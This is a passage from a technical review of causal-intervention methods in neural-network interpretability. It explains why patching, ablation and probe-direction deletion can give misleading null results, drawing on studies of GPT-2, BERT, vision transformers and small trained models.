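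Researchers can easily tell which link failed by comparing the component's activations on the two prompts, which they have already saved. If the activations are nearly identical, the null result doesn't show whether the model uses the component, and the researcher needs another pair of prompts or an ablation. If the activations clearly differ, the null result is evidence about the link from component to output.

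Establishing mediation requires showing that the particular change the input produces in a component affects the output. It is not enough to show separately that the input changes the component and that some edit to the component changes the output. Suppose a component has two coordinates, (x, 1), and the output depends only on the second. The input changes x, and a large enough edit to the second coordinate changes the output. But the input never changes the second coordinate, so its indirect effect through the component is zero.

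Other common experiments each test only one of these two links. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some property from an activation, tests the link from input to component. Vig and colleagues warn that a model may represent information by coincidence and never use it. Steering and zero ablation test the link from component to output. The same two links apply when the component is a latent token or a step in a reasoning trace.

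### Patching in two directions

In a typical patching experiment, the model answers correctly on a *clean* prompt and fails, or gives a different answer, on a *corrupted* one. A researcher can copy an activation in either direction. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the correct answer returns. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the correct answer disappears. (Despite the name, noising in this sense adds no random numbers.)

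Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising and noising are asymmetric. Denoising tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They illustrate this with logic gates, using two components, A and B, that are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

An AND gate with inputs A and B outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Denoising just one input leaves the other at 0, so the output stays at 0 and the patch appears to do nothing. Noising just one input sets it to 0 while the other stays at 1, which lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising detects both A and B.

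An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1. Denoising A restores the output to 1, but noising A has no effect because B is still 1. So denoising misses both inputs of an AND gate, and noising misses both inputs of an OR gate. Patching the gate's own output has an effect in either direction.

The table adds two circuits to these. In all four, the unpatched output is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

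| Output is 1 if | Clean A in corrupted run | Corrupted A in clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both 1 | 0 (no effect) | 0 (effect) |
| A or B is 1 | 1 (effect) | 1 (no effect) |
| At least two of A, B and E are 1 | 0 (no effect) | 1 (no effect) |
| B is 1 (A unused) | 0 (no effect) | 1 (no effect) |

If patching a component in one direction has no effect, researchers should therefore test the other direction, but even two null results are not conclusive. In the third circuit, a two-out-of-three vote, patching A alone has no effect in either direction, just like patching the unused component in the last row. A researcher would have to patch A together with B or E to see that A contributes to the output.

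In real transformers, the OR gate corresponds to the backup heads mentioned earlier, and Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactual methods work badly when several causes are each sufficient on their own. This particularly affects null results because most researchers measure importance by noising or ablation, the methods that miss parallel components.

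Because later layers build on earlier ones, denoising can miss earlier components that the model needs. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to raise the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising detects the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising detects only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects everything before it. Restoring the head alone fails because the word at the position of "Peace" is still wrong.

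But if the corrupted prompt changed only "Nobel" and left "Peace" in place, restoring the head would be enough. So patching the same head in the same direction can give a null result with one corrupted prompt and a full effect with another.

### The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

In mediation terms, the two patching directions differ in which input the model runs on while the component is changed. Y(input, M) is the output when the model runs on that input with the component set to M.

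Denoising effect = Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted, M(corrupted))

Noising effect = Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted))

If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, the denoising effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows a different convention, calling this the "pure" indirect effect and the noising effect the "natural" one, so readers comparing papers have to check which effect "natural" refers to.

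Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the drug example, with treatment as the clean input, the denoising effect of aspirin is 5 and the noising effect is 60 − 30 = 30, so the interaction is 25. The interaction is 1 for either input of the AND gate and −1 for either input of the OR gate.

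Transformers make such interactions hard to avoid. The residual stream always carries information around a component as well as through it, and later layers combine the two nonlinearly. The interaction is zero if everything downstream is linear over the range of the patch. More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that its size is at most

‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

where δ_M is the change in the component between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, and K is the greatest curvature of the downstream function over that range. Similar prompts keep the first two factors small.

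Their measurements fit this. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small once by noising effect and once by denoising effect. On a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation between the rankings was 0.996, where 1 means the same order.

The correlation was much lower on *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model has to predict "Mary" after a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When the corrupted prompts repeated no name, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

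The two directions can give very different results for the same head. L9H9, which helps copy the correct name to the output, has a denoising effect of 2.575 on the logit difference, the largest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but under denoising their effects are close to zero and they rank between 19th and 139th. A researcher who used only denoising could easily dismiss most of them.

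Making the prompts more similar solves only part of the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts that only swap the two names, the interaction nearly disappeared and the rankings agreed. But four of those nine heads then fell outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, including one that had ranked second. This is probably because a swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so much of what these heads detect is the same on both prompts. A researcher who uses such prompts removes most of the interaction but gets null results from the first link instead.

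The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the circuit either. The interaction term shows that a component's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not which part it depends on. A negative value, as in the OR gate, suggests that something else can perform the component's function, but three of the four backup heads with negative interactions had about the same effect whether or not the researchers had ablated the main name-copying heads.

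Tests on models with known circuits can be misleadingly reassuring. Researchers check methods for finding circuits on transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method that succeeds on them may not have been tested on interactions at all.

### Why single effects do not add up

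The components that a researcher patches also interact with each other. For noising, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect of two components is the sum of their single effects plus a cross-interaction, which Gong and colleagues computed for pairs of ablated components. The joint effect is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for the OR gate and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the AND gate. Without the cross-interaction, the AND gate's single effects would add up to 2, counting the same output twice.

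Three components have three pairwise interaction terms and one three-way term. In the two-out-of-three vote, each single effect is 0, each pairwise term is 1 and the three-way term is −2, so they sum to the correct joint effect of 1. With n components there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 interaction terms. For the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit, that is about 67 million, which is too many to measure.

In GPT-2 small, these terms are large enough to reverse the expected order. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the gap. Replacing their outputs lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit heads' outputs have already been replaced.

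Effects came closer to adding up in Vig and colleagues' earlier gender-bias experiments. The sum of the attention heads' separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%, and Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently. They were surprised that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, since the model is nonlinear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the prompts in the attention-head experiments differed by one pronoun, "she" or "he", which keeps interactions small. The same heads' effects may therefore not add up as closely on prompts that differ more.

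### Contrasts and levels

Patching and ablation can also disagree when components do not react to one another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares patching with *weight-space ablation*, which edits the model's parameters so that a component can no longer write in certain directions on any input.

In Khemais's idealised model, each component i adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ(x) that depends on the input. The model's decision is the sign of a score s(x), which is linear in the stream. Let βᵢ be the amount by which one unit of the component's vector changes the score. For a donor input A and a receiver input B, the two interventions change the receiver's score as follows:

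Patching: βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

Ablation: −βᵢαᵢ(B)

Patching depends on the *contrast* between a component's values on the two inputs, while ablation depends only on the component's *level* on the receiver. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Suppose three components each have β = 1, a coefficient of 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, and the receiver's score is −1. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, raising the score to 0.5 and flipping the decision. Ablating any one adds only 0.5, so the score is −0.5 and the decision doesn't change. Each component therefore looks decisive when patched but unnecessary when ablated. Ablating all three together raises the score to 0.5 and flips the decision. Khemais attributes this pattern to redundancy, in which each component has enough contrast to change the answer, but the other two preserve the original answer when it is ablated.

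The opposite can also happen. If a component's coefficient is −2 on both inputs, patching it does nothing, but ablating it adds 2 and flips the decision. The patch has no effect because the first link, from input to component, fails when switching inputs doesn't change the coefficient.

The difference arises because patching substitutes a value from another input, while ablation substitutes nothing. It does not come from editing weights instead of activations. Khemais proves that removing a direction from a single component's output weights has exactly the same effect on a given input as removing that direction's contribution from the component's activation. In five small trained networks, the results of the two removals differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

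Khemais found that sufficiency and necessity partly separate in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. Patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but when the same output was ablated, the model still answered 57% of the receiver's inputs correctly. The output was close to sufficient and clearly not always necessary, although ablating it did a lot of damage.

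The idealised model assumes that the score is linear and that deleting one component does not change the others, so it contains no compensation. A successful patch can still occur together with a harmless ablation in this model, so that combination does not prove that a real model compensated for the ablation. But ablating an attention head in a real transformer violates the second assumption, because the head's output is part of the input to the MLP in the same layer.

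Khemais measured the resulting error in 39 combinations of ablated components. The larger the interaction, the worse the idealised model predicted the edited network's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A threshold separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations but had nine exceptions among all 39. The networks had at most four layers and learned artificial recall tasks, so the experiments do not show how often contrast and level differ in a large language model.

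## What the intervention removed and what it put in its place

When a researcher ablates a component of a network, the components downstream still receive some value in its place and process it as they would any other. The researcher therefore has to ask whether the intervention removed the information in question, and whether the replacement value had effects of its own.

### Five replacement values

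Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are". Most of the network adds 2 to the logit difference ("are" minus "is") if the subject is plural and −2 if it is singular. A component's output c is 6 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones, and later layers add c − 5 to the logit difference, which is therefore 3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones. Half of the test prompts have plural subjects.

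| Replacement for c | Value on a plural prompt | Logit difference on a plural prompt | Accuracy, all prompts | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 50% | 1.43 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 100% | 0.03 |
| Resample | 6 or 4 | 3 or 1 | 100% | 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation 3) | 6 + noise | 3 + noise | 84% | 0.33 |
| Optimal constant | 5 | 2 | 100% | 0.03 |

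An activation is the sum of its average over many inputs and a variation that depends on the input. Here the average is 5 and the variation is +1 or −1. *Zero ablation* removes both parts, while *mean ablation* removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why the two methods test different kinds of importance.

In the example, nearly all the damage comes from removing the average. Later layers still subtract 5, so a zero counts as −5, which is far stronger evidence for a singular subject than c ever gives on a normal run. Someone who tried only zero ablation would see accuracy fall to 50% and might conclude that the model needs c.

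Mean ablation avoids this, but the mean may be a value that the component never takes. In the example, c is always 4 or 6, but its mean is 5. This is harmless when later layers are linear, but a layer with a threshold could respond to 5 differently than to either 4 or 6. Mean ablation can also preserve too much, as it did for the stable component earlier.

*Resample ablation* replaces the component's value with its value on another input chosen at random. The new value is always one that the component really takes, but it may be wrong for the prompt. Half the time, a plural prompt gets the value for a singular subject, so the network receives false information about number instead of none. Resampling also moves the activation further than mean ablation does. If the activation has variance σ², the average squared distance from the original value is σ² for the mean and 2σ² for an independent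 sample. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* gives this as the reason resampling disturbs a network about √2 times as much as mean ablation.

*Gaussian noise* leaves the original value in the sum, so it deletes information only partly, which is why a model can recover from weak noise. Strong noise hides more of the signal but pushes the activation outside its usual range. (Because its strength is adjustable, noise can also serve as a graded dose of damage.)

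### Deleting information and inserting a false signal

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) start by asking how well a model could perform on a task without a given component. If two ablated models both lack the component's information and one performs worse, the missing information can't explain the difference.

An ablation is *total* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, as in zero, mean and resample ablation. It is *partial* if the replacement can still depend on the input. Adding noise is partial, and so is *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the value from an edited version of the same prompt, such as one with different names.

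Replacing a value can hurt performance in two ways. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later components would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the input as a different one, as resampling does in the example. It may instead conflict with information elsewhere in the network, producing a combination that never occurred in training and may make later activations incoherent.

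Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing as small as possible. Let M(x) be the model's normal output on input x, and let M(x, a) be its output when the component has the value a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where L measures how far the ablated output is from the normal one (by KL divergence, for instance) and E is the average over the task's inputs. The *loss gap* of an ablation is the loss that it adds, measured in the same way.

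To see why this constant gives the smallest loss gap among total ablations, let g(a) be the average loss when every input gets the same value a. A total ablation may draw its value at random, but the draw does not depend on the input, so its expected loss is an average of g over the values it draws. This average cannot be lower than the smallest value of g, which is g(a*). In the "is"/"are" example, resampling gives c the value 4 or 6. Both g(4) and g(6) are 0.08, so the expected loss under resampling is also 0.08, while g(5) is 0.03. The argument fails for partial ablations because their replacement values can vary with the input in ways that lower the loss.

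The optimal constant gives the model no more information about the input than any other total ablation, so if another total ablation has a larger loss gap, the excess comes entirely from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this excess for attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, 17.7% of the resampling gap and 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap. For a typical component, then, about nine-tenths of the damage measured by zero ablation came from the inserted zero.

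Zero ablation also ranked the components differently from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods where suitable prompt pairs exist. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. This finds a good constant, but not necessarily the best one. Even the best constant may introduce a small error into the model's computation if every available value carries information that later layers use.

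### What one harmless replacement establishes

If even one total ablation leaves performance intact, the model did not need the component's original value to perform that well on those inputs, regardless of whether other replacements reduce performance. A harmful replacement establishes much less, because another value might have done no harm.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies *registers*, extra tokens that some vision transformers process alongside the patches of an image. Setting the registers to zero after every block in the model DINOv3 reduced classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with the average register activation, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images left accuracy between 62.0% and 62.1%. Segmentation, where the task is to label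 each part of an image, showed the same pattern.

As a positive control, Parodi and colleagues applied mean replacement to the [CLS] token, which summarises the whole image. Accuracy dropped to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, so mean replacement can detect a token whose content matters. The model therefore depends on the registers holding plausible activations, but these can come from any image. The evidence is weaker for DINOv3 than for the older DINOv2 with registers, because the replacements barely altered DINOv3's image patch features (a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the originals, against 0.95 to 0.96 for DINOv2). All these tests used frozen features, and fine-tuning might make a model rely on register content.

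The same pattern occurs in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by how much zeroing them affected the margin, another name for the logit difference. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

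When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the median change in the margin was between 0 and 1%. Replacing them with their mean over other questions also had no effect. This is because the activations hardly vary. A neuron's activation typically differed by 0.12 from its average on other questions, against a typical size of 2.53. The neurons look important for answering questions about capitals by the usual standards, and the model does depend on their nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about the particular question. This makes them close to the placeholder described earlier. The selection method may have contributed, since ranking neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours large, steady activations.

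Zero and resample ablation sometimes agree. In Yavuz's second study, models answered two-step questions such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For a group of 12 neurons selected on each question in Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size and resampling by 1.37 times, so the wrong answer scored higher in both cases. These neurons therefore do more than supply a constant.

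Even here, part of the damage may come from the replacement values. Yavuz also selected neurons that pushed the answer from "Paris" towards "France" when their values were copied from the first step of the question, whose answer is "France". Copying values from an unrelated two-step question into the same neurons still removed 85% to 92% of the median margin, depending on the model. Much of the effect therefore did not require the information about France.

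A harmless replacement leaves several possibilities open:

- The model may use the value without needing it. In the "is"/"are" example, mean ablation leaves accuracy at 100%, but c normally supplies a third of the margin.
- The component may be redundant or compensated, whatever the replacement value.
- The component's presence may matter. Registers and Yavuz's first group of neurons both pass the mean test, but performance suffers when they are zero.
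- The constant may contain the answer. If every test prompt has a plural subject, c is always 6, its mean is 6, and mean ablation changes nothing at all. A total ablation removes only information that distinguishes the test inputs from one another. Optimal ablation is especially exposed to this because it searches for whatever constant suits the test set.

The choice between zero and mean ablation also depends on the question. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation barely separated heads associated with reasoning from heads of the base model, since ablating either set lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The study therefore used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of switching a group of heads off completely, and interpreted large effects only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. This is defensible, but it tests something narrower than whether the model uses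 what those heads compute about the input. If an engineer pruned a head and added its average output back as a fixed bias, which takes almost no extra computation, mean ablation would better predict the result.

### Removing a few components and removing all the others

Different replacement values often lead to the same conclusion. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall. The MLP in the first layer ranked first whether the researchers replaced its value with one from another input, with zero or with the mean. The size of the effects depended on the method.

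*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found similar agreement for components that its method identified as necessary for a prediction. Zero, mean and resample ablation of these gave results within seven percentage points of one another.

The agreement disappeared when the researchers kept only the identified components and replaced everything else. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros did better because many components outside the circuit lower the predicted token's logit, and zeroing them removes this effect along with everything else they contribute, sometimes raising the logit above its normal value. An unchanged prediction may therefore result from two large losses that offset each other. Resampling has the opposite problem, because it fills the rest of the network with signals from other inputs.

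### Matching the size of the disturbance

How much damage an ablation does can also depend on where in the network it occurs, since some places may be disrupted by any change of a given size while others tolerate almost any change. To separate this effect of location from the loss of content, a researcher can compare the ablation with an equally large but meaningless change at the same place.

The MambaVision study did this for an image classifier that combines attention blocks with *Mamba* blocks, which process a sequence step by step while updating a running state. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the control, the researchers added the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the change had the same length and entered at the same point but was unrelated to what the block computed. The *content effect* is the accuracy under the shuffled change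 minus the accuracy under the real ablation, so it is positive if losing the content does extra harm.

The average content effect across the 12 blocks of the smallest model was −0.016 percentage points (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016), with 50,000 images and ten shuffles per block. The interval lies well within ±0.10 points, the range that the researchers had decided before the main runs they would treat as equivalent to zero. A second control, which flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels instead of shuffling them, gave nearly the same result.

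The test can detect effects of content. In two attention-only image models, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, real ablations were worse than shuffled ones by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. But those models also lose more from any single ablation, with average damage per block of 2.1 points in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T, against 0.34 in the smallest MambaVision model. When the researchers scaled the content effects by this damage, MambaVision scored 0.20, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91. The absolute effect in MambaVision is therefore tiny partly because a single block matters so little there.

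These six attention blocks carry content that the model needs, but ablating them one at a time does not reveal it. Removing all six at once lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when the researchers used the same shuffle throughout each stage of the network to keep the changes aligned.

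Changes of equal size can disrupt a model by different amounts. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4, probably because shuffling can put large values into channels that are normally small. A researcher who compared the two without checking for this might conclude that the layer's content harms performance.

The choice of control can also change the conclusion about a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* first compared zeroing a task's circuit with zeroing a random set containing the same number of heads and MLP blocks. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt more, which suggests that its components matter. The researchers then zeroed the circuits of other tasks. With one of the two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing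 another task's circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. This second comparison shows that the components are mostly not specific to one task. Experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

### Checking that the information is gone

A null result is also weak evidence about the target's role if the target survived the intervention. The target often survives when a researcher trains a linear probe to read a variable from a layer and then deletes the direction the probe uses. Deleting a direction w (a vector of length 1) means replacing the activation h with h − (h·w)w. If the model still performs well, researchers usually conclude that it doesn't need the variable at that layer.

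Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether deleting a probe's direction removes the variable that the probe reads. The experiments used small sequence models trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (*Parity*), the result of a series of permutations (*S₃*), and how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested (*Dyck*). After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's, so the deletion had removed only one way of reading the variable and left the variable in place.

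Jiang explains this with a layer that stores a binary variable y twice, so that h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model reads the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it reads the second. Either way, y is still in the layer, so the experiment didn't test how the model performs without it.

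This is the redundant network again, with both copies inside one component. The null result is consistent with a model that depends completely on y. The collapse is slightly more informative than Jiang allows because it shows that the model reads the first coordinate, but it does not show that the model would fail if it could use the other copy.

*Iterative nullspace projection* remedies this by training a probe, deleting the direction it found, training another on what remains, and repeating until no linear probe does better than chance. In the example, the second round also deletes the second coordinate, leaving (0, 0).

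Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already combined this procedure with a test of the model's behaviour. They applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. As one control, they deleted the same number of random directions. As another, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to see whether the loss of that property explained the damage.

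A probe could initially detect whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting 36 directions reduced the probe's accuracy to 59%, but BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting the directions that encoded coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Probes could easily read both properties before deletion, but only deleting part of speech made BERT's predictions less accurate.

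Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the edit came too late. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in those tests. When they hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for erasing random directions. These effects are small, but larger than one would expect from the null result.

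In Jiang's experiments, the full procedure showed that the models needed the seemingly unused representation for most of their accuracy above chance. Deleting a single direction on Parity and S₃ had removed at most 4.9% of the small models' accuracy above chance. Iterative projection removed between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while projecting out random subspaces of the same dimension removed at most 3.9%. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on Parity. Under iterative projection, Pythia-160M lost 71% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces.

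The erasure was incomplete in most runs of the pretrained models. Only 4 of 16 reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. On the bracket task, even deleting 256 random directions produced a loss of 0.42 for Pythia. No one has shown the same reversal in a large model that was not fine-tuned for the task.

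The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect. In one run of a small Mamba model on Parity, 23 deletions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to chance, yet the model still solved the task. The deletions were in the final layer, and nothing after it could have computed parity again from the input. The answer must therefore still have been present in a form that linear probes couldn't detect, even though the result looks like an ideal null.

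A large loss after projection is open to question because projection can insert a false signal as well as remove information. Subtracting (h·w)w sets the activation along w to zero, so projection is a zero ablation in the chosen directions. Random subspaces of the same dimension control for the number of directions removed, but not necessarily for how large the activations were along them. Jiang did match this for single directions, and removing random directions with similar variance did almost no damage. For whole subspaces, setting the activation along each deleted direction to its mean instead of zero would help show whether the loss came from the missing information or the false signal.

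### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals the input, and all of it comes through h₃. The first unit, h₁, is *causally disconnected*, meaning that changing its value never affects the output. The second unit, h₂, is *dormant*. It is zero on every input, but setting it to another value would change the output.

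Suppose we patch from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1. Patching h₁, h₂, or both leaves y at 1, since h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is zero in both runs. Suppose we instead patch only the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 2 in h₁, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 1 to each unit. The hidden vector becomes (2, 1, 1), and y is 2 + 1 = 3. This is the same result we would get if the direction carried x, but it occurs because the patch uses the difference in h₁ to activate h₂, which is normally dormant.

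Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They patched a middle-layer MLP between prompts that differed in the order of the two names, and measured how far the logit difference moved towards the wrong name (0% means no change). Patching the whole MLP moved it by −8%, which agrees with earlier work that found no significant role for that MLP. Patching a single direction, found by optimisation, moved it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that has no path to the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Removing that part should have made no difference if the direction carried the signal.

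So an effect from one direction doesn't overturn a null result for the whole component. Researchers could disagree about what to call such a direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of the three-unit network makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one and h₃ look like part of a cancelling pair. In a real transformer, that reinterpretation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it, which they find implausible.

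It is also unclear how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many common interventions push activations away from values that occur naturally. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it activates hidden pathways. Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways to be common, while others dispute this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested patching on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, after planting hidden pathways in them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally. They then used an optimiser to search for a direction that, when patched, would switch the model's answer between "he" and "she". For the types of pathway that drove neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the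 planted pathway.

In unmodified models, standard interventions rarely showed signs of this. Liu and Chen reran successful patches while holding later neurons within the ranges they have on normal runs. This restriction removed more than a typical margin in at most 0.8% of cases for every model and task. The same check detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their usual range. But it detected at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, so such pathways could be common without showing up in these results.

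## Stability under small changes and the power of the test

An intervention on a component that the model uses can give a null result if the change is too small to affect later layers, or if the effect is too small for the experiment to detect. A larger change may solve the first problem, while the second needs more data or a more sensitive measure.

### Why a small change may have no effect

The simplest reason a small change can have no effect is a threshold. Some neurons output zero for any negative input, so moving the input from −3 to −1 doesn't change the output, but moving it to 2 does.

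Attention weights come from a softmax over scores, so they level off near 0 and 1. If a head splits its attention between two tokens and gives one a weight of 0.999, their scores differ by about 6.9. Lowering the favoured token's score by 1 reduces its weight only to 0.997. Lowering it by 6.9 reduces the weight to 0.5, and by 10 to 0.04. More generally, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, a small attention weight *a* becomes large only once its score changes by about log(1/*a*).

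Normalisation can also hide a change, because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each block uses it. If the rescaling divides a vector by its length, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so doubling the vector has no effect. Changes in other directions have less effect when the vector is long. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns a vector of length 50 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 500 by 0.6 degrees.

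Later layers may also suppress small disturbances. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, explain that a model computing with such features has to correct this interference. The same correction might also remove the effect of a small edit.

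### Reading a dose-response curve

A researcher can test for stability by changing the component in steps. Let A be its normal activation and B its activation on a prompt with a different answer. Each step replaces A with

A + α(B − A)

where α is the dose. A dose of 0 changes nothing, and a dose of 1 is an ordinary patch. The table gives the effect on the output in four invented cases, where 0 means the original answer and 1 means the answer that goes with B.

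| Component | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used, graded | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 5 |
| Used, stable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect at natural values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | incoherent text |

At doses up to 0.4, the stable component looks the same as an idle one. The two differ once the component reaches a value typical of another answer. The test only works if A and B differ, and a flat curve doesn't exclude redundancy or compensation, because only one component has changed. In the last row, the damage at α = 5 shows that an extreme value disrupts the model, but not that the model normally uses the component.

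A standard ablation tests only one dose per prompt. Ahmad and colleagues placed ablations on a dose axis and found that most of the compensating components they tested responded nearly linearly. The dose from zero or mean ablation varied across prompts, depending on the component's normal values, so the average effect of either ablation combines results from several points on the dose-response curve.

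A gradient, the slope of the output at the component's current value, measures the effect of an extremely small change. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches with little compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this method underestimated the effects of many of the queries and keys that determine attention weights in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. Patching many of these queries and keys changed attention weights substantially, which suggests that the softmax had levelled off at the starting point.

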